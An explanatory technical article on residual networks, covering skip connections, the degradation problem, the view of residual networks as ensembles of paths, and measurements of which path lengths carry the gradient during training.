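# Residual networks as ensembles of short paths, and whether training favours shallow computation

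## What is a residual network, and why were skip connections added?

A residual network is a neural network made of modules that each add their output to their input and pass on the sum, whereas the modules of an ordinary network pass on only their output. Four researchers at Microsoft introduced the design in 2015 for recognising objects in photographs, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it. Adding the input made it practical to train networks of a hundred layers or more, but left open whether such a network, once trained, carries out a computation a hundred steps long or a much shorter one.

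### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant to each entry of the result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

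Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (these derivatives make up the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of examples.

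Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient. It works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to multiply by the derivative of each layer it passes. The signal that reaches an early layer is therefore a product with one factor for every later layer. Suppose each layer handles a single number and has a derivative of 0.8. After fifty layers the signal has shrunk to 0.8 to the power 50, about 0.00001, and the first layer's weights hardly change. This is the vanishing gradient problem. With a derivative of 1.2, the product is about 9,100 and the weight updates become large and erratic, which is the exploding gradient problem. Real layers have matrices of derivatives instead of single numbers, but long products of matrices can shrink or grow in the same way.

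By 2015 there were two partial remedies. One was to choose the random starting weights so that signals keep roughly the same spread from layer to layer. The other was to add normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard average and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. Image networks usually use batch normalisation, which computes the average and spread over a batch of examples, while language models usually use layer normalisation, which computes them within one example. With these remedies, plain networks a few tens of layers deep would begin to train.

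### The degradation problem

Deep plain networks did not train well, though. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) trained plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, searching forty combinations of training settings to find good ones. The 10-layer network did very well on the training data, but the deeper ones did markedly worse.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a plain 56-layer network had higher training error than a plain 20-layer one. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. He and colleagues called this increase in training error with depth the degradation problem.

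This is odd because a 56-layer network at least as good as the 20-layer one must exist. Adding 36 layers that each return their input unchanged to the end of the trained 20-layer network produces a 56-layer network that makes exactly the same predictions. Gradient descent failed to find a solution as good as this.

He and colleagues thought that vanishing gradients, the obvious explanation, were unlikely to be why their deep plain networks trained poorly. The networks used batch normalisation, the gradients had a healthy size when checked, and training for three times as long did not fix the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason for later study. The gradient check is good evidence against the simple explanation that early layers receive almost no signal. It is weaker evidence against subtler versions of the vanishing-gradient explanation,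 because a large gradient can still be a poor guide to how the weights should change.

### The residual module

Their fix was to change what each group of layers has to compute. A residual module takes an input x and returns

y = x + f(x),

where f is a short stack of layers, usually two. The skip connection is the route that carries x past f unchanged. It has no weights and costs almost nothing to run. The name "residual" comes from the job left to f, which has to supply only the difference between the input and the desired output. If the best thing for a module to do is nothing, gradient descent can push the weights of f towards zero, and that ought to be easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its own input. In the few places where the network shrinks the image and x and f(x) differ in size, the skip connection pads x with zeros or multiplies it by a learned matrix.

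Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks in each row below have the same depth and the same number of weights. The figures are the percentage of validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Depth in layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
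| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers, skip connections sped up training but hardly changed the final error. Going from 18 to 34 layers slightly raised the error of plain networks but lowered that of residual networks by nearly three percentage points. The team went on to train networks with as many as 152 layers, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110 (the best of five runs). A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

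Skip connections can reduce degradation without eliminating it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports experiments on simplified networks in which going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse without skip connections and about 1.5 times worse with them.

Skip connections were already in use before residual networks appeared in December 2015. Seven months earlier, Srivastava and colleagues had trained highway networks of up to 100 layers. Each highway layer computes y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x, where H is an ordinary layer and T is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The layer passes its input through unchanged when T = 0 and acts as an ordinary layer when T = 1. The residual module has no gate and always passes on the whole of x.

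### Keeping the skip connection clean

The first residual modules had a blemish. They applied a ReLU after the addition, so the sum itself was altered at every step. In the following year He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the normalisation and the ReLU inside f, ahead of the weights. This "pre-activation" module leaves nothing on the main route except additions. Writing y₀ for what enters the first module and yᵢ for what leaves module i, the output after n modules is a running sum:

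yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁).

The derivative of yₙ with respect to any earlier yᵢ is then 1 plus the derivative of the terms added after module i. The 1 comes from the skip connections, which carry the gradient at the top of the network to every module below without passing it through any weights. The whole gradient would vanish only if the second term were almost exactly −1, which is unlikely to happen for all the examples in a batch at once.

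If each f has a derivative of 0.05, again using one number per layer, fifty plain layers would multiply the gradient by around 10 to the power −65. In fifty residual modules, each factor is 1.05 and the product is about 11. With a derivative of 0.8, however, each residual factor would be 1.8 and the product would run into the trillions. Skip connections therefore protect against vanishing gradients much better than against exploding ones, and they work best when each module makes a small change.

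The protection also depends on leaving x unchanged. If each skip connection multiplies its input by some number λ, the 1 becomes λ to the power of the number of modules, which shrinks or grows exponentially with depth unless λ is 1. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network whose normal test error was 6.61%. Halving the signal on every skip connection pushed the error above 20%, which they counted as failure. Halving both x and f(x) gave 12.35%, and putting a learned matrix on every skip connection gave 12.22%. A learned matrix can copy its input, so this last network could represent everything the original could. Its training error was still higher because gradient descent failed to find an equally good solution.

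The pre-activation module reduced the error only slightly at 110 layers, from 6.61% to 6.37%, but at 1,001 layers it cut the error from 7.61% to 4.92%.

This later version matters for the question of depth because Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used it in their CIFAR-10 experiments in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each module applies normalisation, a ReLU and a convolution, twice in that order, and counts as two layers. Their network had 54 modules, or 108 layers, plus a convolution at the start and a classifier at the end, for a total of 110 layers.

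### The same rule in language models

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Attention modules, which move information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with feed-forward modules, which process each vector separately. Both follow y = x + f(x). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum x the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus every f(x) added so far. One transformer "layer" is usually an attention module followed by a feed-forward module, so the 96 layers of GPT-3 contain 192 residual modules. The usual update, which *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) gives as x + F(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalisation, puts the normalisation inside the branch, much as in the 2016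 image networks.

This rule kept its original form for about a decade, and a recent attempt to loosen it caused the problem that the 2016 analysis predicts. "Hyper-connections" widen the residual stream into several parallel copies and use learned matrices to mix them between modules. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that in a model with 27 billion parameters the product of these matrices could amplify a signal some 3,000 times, and that the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. They restored stability by requiring each matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1, which keeps the average signal constant however many matrices are multiplied together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 1.6 trillion parameters with this constraint. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise the plain sum because it gives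 all earlier outputs equal weight and keeps growing, so each new layer has less influence. They give the earlier outputs learned weights instead, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the 93-layer model Kimi K3 uses this method. Some frontier models have replaced the plain sum, but the replacements still let information bypass layers.

### Which solution does training find?

Degradation concerns whether gradient descent can fit the training data. Even when it can, a large network can usually fit the same data in many ways, so we can also ask which solution training reaches. Suppose the data map 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The rules y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit perfectly, since the extra term in the second is zero at all three points. At x = 3, however, the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. A training process's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at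 one such solution over others that fit equally well. It can come from the architecture, the starting weights or gradient descent itself.

Possible solutions for a deep residual network may differ in how much depth they use. One might need every module, each building on the output of the one before, while another might do most of the computation in a few modules and make only small adjustments in the rest. Early measurements gave some evidence for the second kind. Kaiming He and colleagues found that layers in a 110-layer residual network produced smaller outputs than layers in a 20-layer one, so each layer changed the signal less. In the 50-layer highway networks of Srivastava and colleagues, most of the change happened in roughly the first 10 layers for handwritten digits and the first 30 for a harder set of images.

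Veit and colleagues then removed single modules from their trained 110-layer network without retraining it. Removing any module except the few that shrink the image made no noticeable difference to the error, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer plain network left it no more accurate than chance. They also treated the residual network as a collection of paths, each going through some modules and skipping the rest, and estimated that most of the gradient during training came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long. Yet the 110-layer networks of 2015 had beaten the 56-layer ones on the same images, so the extra layers helped even though very little of the gradient seemed to pass through more than 34 layers in a row.

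## In what sense is a residual network a collection of paths?

Veit and colleagues' figure of 10 to 34 layers is the length of paths that go through some modules and skip the rest. The gradient of a residual network is exactly a sum over its paths, but the output is a sum over paths only if the modules are linear. If the modules are nonlinear, splitting the output into contributions from short paths is an approximation that works best when each module changes the running sum very little.

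### Unrolling three modules

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (the first version of their paper), reached this "unraveled view" by substituting the rule y = x + f(x) into itself. In a network of three modules, the last one gives

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂).

Since y₂ is y₁ + f₂(y₁), we can replace it in both places:

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁)).

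Now y₁ appears four times. Replacing each one with y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The input y₀ appears eight times in the last line, and each appearance is one path. The functions that enclose a given y₀ are the modules on its path. Nothing encloses the first y₀, so its path skips every module, while the last is inside f₁, f₂ and f₃, so its path goes through all three. A binary code can label each path, with a 1 for each module the path goes through and a 0 for each one it skips.

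| Path length in modules | Codes | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 |

Each extra module doubles the number of paths, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths. A plain network has only one path, which goes through every layer.

The number of paths of length k is the number of ways to choose k modules out of n, written C(n,k). Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The 110-layer network has 54 modules and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. The mean path length is 27 modules, and over 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 modules, or 38 to 70 layers. Veit and colleagues found that the paths that matter for training go through 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers, but these are 0.45% of all paths. Path counts alone therefore don't make the network shallow. The claim that short paths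 dominate also requires each long path to carry far less gradient than a short one.

The number of paths, 2ⁿ, also does not measure how much a network computes. An anonymous reviewer of Veit and colleagues' paper pointed out that the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ) has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, yet hardly anyone would call it exponentially more complex than x₁x₂…xₙ.

### Where the paths add up

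If every module is linear, it multiplies its input by a matrix: fᵢ(x) = Aᵢx. Two modules then give

y₂ = (I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀ = y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₂A₁y₀,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. There is one term for each of the four paths. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write out the general case, in which n linear modules give an exact sum of 2ⁿ terms. Each term is the product of the matrices along one path, so we can work out what a path contributes without knowing anything about the others.

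When the modules are nonlinear, a residual network's output is generally not the sum of its paths' separate outputs, because f(a + b) is generally not f(a) + f(b). Suppose the input is 1, the first module computes f₁(x) = −3x, and the second is a ReLU. After the first module, the running sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The ReLU turns −2 into 0, and adding that to the running sum gives an output of −2. Computed separately, the four paths give 1 for skipping both modules, −3 for the first alone, 1 for the second alone, and ReLU(−3) = 0 for the two in sequence. These add up to −1, not −2.

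In *Wider or Deeper*, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) concluded that a network of two modules has only three separate terms: y₀, f₁(y₀) and f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). A network of n modules has n + 1, so the number of terms grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. The last term contains every module, so not all the terms are shallow.

The gradient is different, because derivatives combine linearly even when the modules do not. For a given input, let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of fᵢ at the value that reached module i. The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input as

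(I + Jₙ)…(I + J₂)(I + J₁),

which multiplies out into exactly 2ⁿ terms, one per path. Veit and colleagues' measurements of the gradient therefore rest on an exact decomposition. However, each Jᵢ depends on yᵢ₋₁, which all the earlier modules helped to compute. A path of five modules in the gradient is not a network of five modules, because the whole network has to run before we know the derivatives along the path.

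A nonlinear network's output can also be written as an exact sum of 2ⁿ terms if the terms are interactions between modules. We find these terms by switching modules off in every possible combination while leaving the skip connections in place. The interaction between two modules is the output with both on, minus the output with only the first on, minus the output with only the second on, plus the output with both off. In the ReLU example this is −2 − (−2) − 2 + 1 = −1, whereas feeding one module's output directly into the other gives 0. Adding the interaction to the baseline of 1 and the separate effects of −3 and 1 gives the correct output, −2. For linear modules, the interactions are the same as the path terms.

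In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this calculation, called Möbius inversion, to trained ImageNet networks. An 18-layer network has eight modules, so they ran all 256 combinations on 10,000 images. The interactions added up to the full output, to within rounding error. Adding up the outputs of the 256 reduced networks instead gave a result about 79 times too large, and its top prediction matched the full network's on only 0.6% of images. This second sum would be wrong even for a linear network, because each reduced network already includes every shorter path through its remaining modules. The error therefore shows that a reduced network is not a path, but it does not measure how nonlinear the modules are.

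### Expanding the output when modules are small

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put a number λ in front of each module's output, so that a module returns x + λF(x). A smaller λ means a smaller branch scale, which is the size of what a module adds relative to the running sum. Their Residual Expansion Theorem sorts the output of n modules by powers of λ. For an input z, the output is

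z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The first sum runs over all modules and the second over all pairs in which module i comes before module j. Fⱼ′(z) is the matrix of derivatives of Fⱼ at z.

Two modules are enough to show where the derivative comes from. The first turns z into z + λF₁(z), and the second then adds λF₂(z + λF₁(z)). Since λF₁(z) is small, F₂ changes by roughly its derivative times that amount:

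λF₂(z + λF₁(z)) ≈ λF₂(z) + λ²F₂′(z)F₁(z).

Module 2 receives z with a little of F₁(z) added, and the second-order term is the change this addition makes to module 2's output. This differs from the plain composition F₂(F₁(z)), which would be module 2's response to F₁(z) alone. If both modules are linear, the derivative of module 2 is its matrix A₂, and the term becomes the composition A₂A₁z.

With F₁(z) = z, F₂(z) = z², λ = 0.1 and z = 3, the first module gives 3.3, and the second adds 0.1 × 3.3² = 1.089, for an output of 4.389. The second-order expansion gives 3 + 0.1 × (3 + 9) + 0.01 × (6 × 3) = 4.38. Replacing the derivative term, 6 × 3, with the composition F₂(F₁(3)) = 9 would give 4.29.

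The missing 0.009 comes from the curvature of F₂ and is a third-order term, even though there are only two modules. So from third order on, the power of λ no longer equals path length, and order k can have more than C(n,k) terms. The expansion also needs smooth modules. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so in a ReLU network the formula is reliable only while the modules' additions are too small to switch any ReLU on or off.

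The jet expansions of Chen and colleagues bring back the plain compositions. Dherin and Munn expand every module around the same point z, whereas a jet expansion expands a module around each part of its input separately and takes a weighted average. In its simplest form it replaces f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) with

w f₂(y₀) + (1 − w) f₂(f₁(y₀)) + a remainder,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Each of the 2ⁿ paths then becomes a function in its own right. The cost is a remainder that need not shrink as one includes more derivatives. In the ReLU example, w = ½ gives 0.5 where the true value is 0. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the method as a way of rewriting a network, not approximating it. They use it to study language models without running them on any text, for instance by extracting statistics about which tokens tend to follow which.

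### Which orders are largest

Suppose that each product of modules and derivatives in Dherin and Munn's expansion has a size of about 1, and that all of them point the same way. Counting one term for each set of k modules, order k has size C(n,k)λᵏ. If λ = 1/n, this becomes

C(n,k)/nᵏ = (1/k!) × (1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n)…(1 − (k − 1)/n),

which tends to 1/k! as the network gets deeper. For 54 modules the sizes at orders 1 to 4 are 1, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04. Orders 0 to 3 make up about 98% of the total however many modules there are, because λ shrinks fast enough to offset the growing number of terms. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond*, had already derived the 1/k! decay, and used it to argue that a deep residual network resembles a two-layer one.

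How low the dominant orders are depends on the assumed size of each module's factor. If that factor were 10 instead of 1, order k would have size 10ᵏ/k!, which is largest around order 10. The dominant orders would still not grow with depth, but they would no longer be very low.

The result also changes if the terms have random signs. A sum of N terms of size 1 has size N if they all point the same way, but with random signs they partly cancel and the typical size is √N. Order k then has size √C(n,k) × λᵏ. The table compares the two assumptions for 54 modules and an input of size 1. The average order weights each order by its size when the terms line up, and by its squared size when the signs are random.

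| λ | Output size, terms line up | Average order | Output size, random signs | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 1/√n | about 980 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 27 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 27 |

With λ = 1, the output explodes whether the terms line up or have random signs, and Dherin and Munn argue that this is why very deep residual networks have needed normalisation layers. With λ = 1/n, the output stays moderate if the terms line up, but the modules have almost no effect if the signs are random. With λ = 1/√n, the output stays moderate only if the signs are random.

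Networks at the start of training are close to the random-sign case, because their weights are independent random numbers. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved that the critical scale is then 1/√n. A much larger scale makes the signal explode as depth grows, and a much smaller one leaves the input almost unchanged. If the starting weights vary smoothly from one module to the next, the critical scale is 1/n. Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026), in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*, proved that between these cases the critical scale moves from 1/√n towards 1/n as the correlation between layers' weights fades more slowly with distance. Training changes the weights and may align terms that were not aligned at first, so these theorems do not determine the right λ for a trained network.

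Dherin and Munn tested the two scales on CIFAR-10, with modules of two convolutional layers and ten learning rates for each setting. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Setting | 10 modules | 100 modules | 1,000 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| λ = 1, batch normalisation | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

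Without normalisation, λ = 1 reached 85.2% accuracy with 10 modules and failed to train with 100 or 1,000. Scaling by 1/√n was clearly more accurate than scaling by 1/n with 100 and 1,000 modules, but the difference with 10 was within the margin of error. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher orders too much. That is plausible, but 1/n also shrinks the first-order terms and starts training from a network that barely changes its input, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the higher orders made the difference.

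In a 16-module network, they also found that test accuracy rose with λ up to 1/√n, and that training diverged above this limit. As λ neared the limit, the trained networks became smoother, meaning their outputs responded less to small changes in the input. Giving the higher orders more weight therefore does not necessarily produce a more complicated function.

Ordinary trained networks may not be in the range where low orders dominate. Yan and colleagues squared the size of every interaction and summed the squares at each order. The sum was largest at order 5 of 8 in the 18-layer network and order 10 of 16 in a 34-layer one. In the smaller network, interactions among three or fewer modules made up only about 14% of the total across all orders. Multiplying every module's output by 0.1 after training lowered the average order from 5.0 to 1.1, as the theory predicts, but it did not preserve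 the network's predictions. Even with a multiplier of 0.5, the network agreed with its original predictions on only 5% of images.

This is good evidence that low-order terms alone do not describe these two networks, but much weaker evidence that the networks rely on organised computations of five or ten steps. If the outputs of all the reduced networks were unrelated random numbers, the same calculation would give average orders of about 5.3 and 10.7, close to the measured 5.0 and 9.9. The high-order interactions could largely reflect erratic behaviour when most of a network's modules are missing. Both networks are also short, so each module probably makes a larger change than in a network of 54 modules.

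### How well the word "ensemble" fits

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined by averaging or voting. Researchers usually train the members separately, from different random starting weights, so that they make somewhat different mistakes and the combined prediction is more accurate than a typical member's. The six residual networks that together won the 2015 ImageNet contest were an ensemble in this sense.

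The paths of a residual network share their weights. A network with 54 modules has 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths but only 54 sets of module weights, and each module lies on half of the paths. Training adjusts the paths together to improve their combined output, without requiring any single path to make good predictions by itself.

Joint training can make an ensemble much less accurate even when its members share no weights. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet in two ways. When each network minimised its own loss, the average of the five was right on 68.1% of test images, compared with 62.7% when the five minimised the loss of their average. The jointly trained networks had learned to shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancelled out on the training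 data but less well on new data. We therefore cannot assume that paths trained together have the benefits of an ordinary ensemble. The experiment does not imply that residual networks should perform badly, though, since their paths are not complete networks.

The 2016 paper's first title said that residual networks "are exponential ensembles", but its final title, which the reviewers suggested, says only that they "behave like ensembles". One reviewer complained that the paper never defined "ensemble". Another noted that the experiments did not rule out an "echo chamber" in which all the members vote the same way. In the published version, the main evidence for ensemble-like behaviour is that accuracy falls smoothly as one deletes more modules. This evidence concerns how the network responds to damage, not how it is built.

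Boosting is a closer formal match than averaging. A boosting algorithm trains weak classifiers in sequence, each correcting the errors of the combination so far. In *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017) attached a linear classifier to the running sum after each module and treated the change in the (suitably scaled) score between successive modules as a weak classifier. These changes add up exactly to the network's final score because the intermediate scores cancel. There is about one weak classifier per module, and each depends on all the modules before it. In this view, the network makes a series of corrections to one estimate rather than taking a vote among independent models. Huang and colleagues also proved that training error falls exponentially with depth if every module brings at least a small improvement, but their proof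 applies to their method of training modules one at a time, not to ordinary backpropagation.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, applied the ensemble idea by building networks with several functions in parallel in each module. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per module had a test error of 6.42%, against 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with about the same number of weights. They saw this as support for the ensemble view, but it shows only that a short, wide network can do almost as well on this task, not that the 110-layer network works by averaging. The number of paths does not explain the result, because the 14-layer network has roughly ten billion times fewer than the 110-layer network. A gradient path can go through any one of the ten functions in a module or skip them all, so its six modules give 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. Some depth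 was still useful, since an 8-layer version with 23 functions per module and about the same number of weights had an error of 7.37%.

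## Which paths carry the gradient during training?

Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the gradient in their 110-layer network came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, out of a possible 54. They added up the sizes of the gradients along many paths, which is only a rough guide to how much each path length matters. Later experiments support the practical conclusion that image networks of this kind can learn about as well without the longer paths. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement for a large language model.

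### The gradient along one path

The gradient of the loss, like the derivative of the output, is exactly a sum over paths. If g is the gradient at the output of a 54-module network, written as a row of numbers, the gradient at the input is

g(I + J₅₄)…(I + J₂)(I + J₁),

where Jᵢ is again module i's matrix of derivatives. The path that goes through modules 3 and 40 only, for example, contributes gJ₄₀J₃.

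*Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result, which gives the gradient at any point in the network. The location matters because a module's weights affect the loss only through that module's output and what later modules do with it. The gradient for the first module's weights can pass through any of the 53 modules above it, while the gradient for the last module's weights passes through no other module. Measuring at the network's input therefore gives longer paths than measuring at most of the weights would.

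### How Veit and colleagues measured it

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along paths of a given length k in a fully trained 54-module network for CIFAR-10. They ran a batch of training images forward through the whole network, then picked k modules at random. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the function f in those k modules and only through the skip connection in all the others. They recorded the norm of the gradient (its length as a vector) when it reached the input, and took 1,000 measurements for each k.

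The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially as path length k increased. Multiplying the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length gives an estimate of the total gradient that length supplies. The range of 5 to 17 modules comes from this estimate.

A simple model reproduces this result. Suppose that each module on a path multiplies the size of the gradient by r. In a network of n modules, a path of length k then carries rᵏ times the gradient at the output, and the C(n,k) paths of that length carry C(n,k)rᵏ between them. These amounts add up to (1 + r)ⁿ over all lengths, so the share that comes from length k is

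C(n,k)rᵏ / (1 + r)ⁿ = C(n,k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p = r/(1 + r).

This is again a binomial distribution, but for a coin that lands heads with probability p. With n = 54 and r = 0.25, p is 0.2 and the mean length is 10.8 modules. Paths 5 to 17 modules long contribute about 97% of the total.

| Path length in modules | Number of paths | Gradient per path | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0006% |
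| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.001 | 1.8% |
| 11 | 96 billion | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.3% |
| 17 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6% |
| 27 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00006% |

The path that skips every module carries more gradient than any other, but it is only one path. Paths through 27 modules are the most numerous, but each carries so little gradient that together they supply less than that one path. Paths between these two lengths supply most of the gradient, because there are many of them and each carries more than a 27-module path does.

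The range depends heavily on r. The mean length would be 18 modules if r were 0.5, and about 5 if r were 0.1. The mean also depends strongly on where the gradient is measured. With r = 0.25, the gradient reaching a module's weights passes through an average of 20% of the modules above it. Averaged over all 54 modules, this is only 5.3 modules.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about training. It used a network that had finished training, so it did not measure the gradient while the network was learning, and the lengths of the paths that carry the gradient can change during training. It also sampled 1,000 paths at each length, from as many as 1.9 × 10¹⁵. This gives a good average if paths of the same length carry similar amounts of gradient, but if a few carry far more than the rest, a sample of 1,000 would probably miss them.

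### Adding up norms

A larger problem is that multiplying the average norm by the number of paths gives the size of their total gradient only if all the gradients point the same way. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so the product is an upper limit on the gradient that paths of a given length supply, and the true amount could be much smaller.

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a simple example of cancellation. Each module in a chain handles one number, and the modules alternately add and subtract a fraction a of their input. Each pair multiplies the gradient by (1 + a)(1 − a) = 1 − a², so the gradient shrinks with depth. One path skips every module and carries the output gradient down intact, but the other paths cancel most of it.

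The table below applies three assumptions to 54 modules with r = 0.25. In the middle row, the path gradients point in unrelated directions, so their squared norms add, rather than the norms themselves. The total norm is then the square root of (1 + r²)⁵⁴, and the mean path length weights each path by its squared norm.

| How the path gradients combine | Full gradient, relative to the output gradient | Mean path length |
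|---|---|---|
| All point the same way | 171,000 | 10.8 |
| Unrelated directions | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Signs alternate from module to module | 0.17 | Not meaningful |

The norm of a path of length k is 0.25ᵏ in every row, so the method of Veit and colleagues would produce the same curve in all three cases. In the last row, the contributions of all odd lengths cancel exactly. The largest remaining contributions are 1, −1.69, 1.37 and −0.71, from paths of 0, 2, 4 and 6 modules respectively. The total of 0.17 can't sensibly be divided into percentages, because these parts are larger than the whole and have opposite signs.

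If r is near 0.25, the first row implies that the gradient explodes, growing 171,000-fold on its way down, which is unlikely in a network that trains well. The middle row seems closer to the truth, which would make the paths that matter even shorter than 5 to 17 modules. But this is a guess about directions, which the original experiment did not measure. If the short paths cancel each other, the long ones could carry a larger share of the gradient.

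A mathematical bound does not rule out a large contribution from long paths either. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) considers modules whose derivative matrices never lengthen a vector by more than a factor of p. The gradient from all paths of β or more modules is at most the gradient at the output times the sum of C(n,k)pᵏ over k from β to n. For p = 0.25 and β = 18, this sum is about 2,600, which is 1.5% of 171,000 but some 500 times the full gradient in the middle row.

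### Path length depends on where one draws the line

The length of a path also depends on what counts as skipping a module. We normally split a module's derivative into I, for the skip connection, and J, for the function f, but we could instead split it into (1 − γ)I and γI + J, for any number γ. The choice of γ doesn't affect the full gradient, but it changes how much of the gradient is assigned to each path length.

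Fagnou and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small language model with the GPT-2 architecture using only the gradient from short paths. Training diverged under the normal split but worked when they set γ to 0.2, a value they chose with little tuning. They believe the normal split failed because transformer layers learn to cancel part of what their skip connections carry, but they left the explanation for future work.

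A simple example shows how such cancellation could cause the trouble. Suppose each of 24 modules has J = −0.2, so that it multiplies the gradient by 0.8. The full gradient is then 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005. Under the normal split, paths of length 0 contribute 1, paths of length 1 contribute −4.8, and paths of length 2 contribute 11.04. Stopping after length 1 gives −3.8, which is hundreds of times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign. With γ = 0.2, the "skip" part of each module is 0.8 and the other part is zero, so the paths of length 0 give the full gradient exactly.

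*The exploding gradient problem demystified* extends this idea to networks with no skip connections. One can write any layer as the function it computed at the start of training plus the change that training has made to it. At each layer, a path then goes through either the change or the original function, and taking the original function counts as a skip. If the changes are small, short paths also dominate a plain network in this sense. The measurements by Veit and colleagues therefore depend partly on the network and partly on the choice of the unchanged input as the baseline. This baseline is natural for residual networks, because the skip connection passes the input through unchanged, but it is not the only one.

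### Training without the long paths

A more direct test is to remove the long paths and see whether the network still learns. Veit and colleagues retrained their network from scratch, using only a random 23 of its 54 modules for each batch. Paths through 23 modules have an average length of 11.5, close to the middle of the 5-to-17 range. The retrained network had a test error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained with all its modules, a difference that was not statistically significant.

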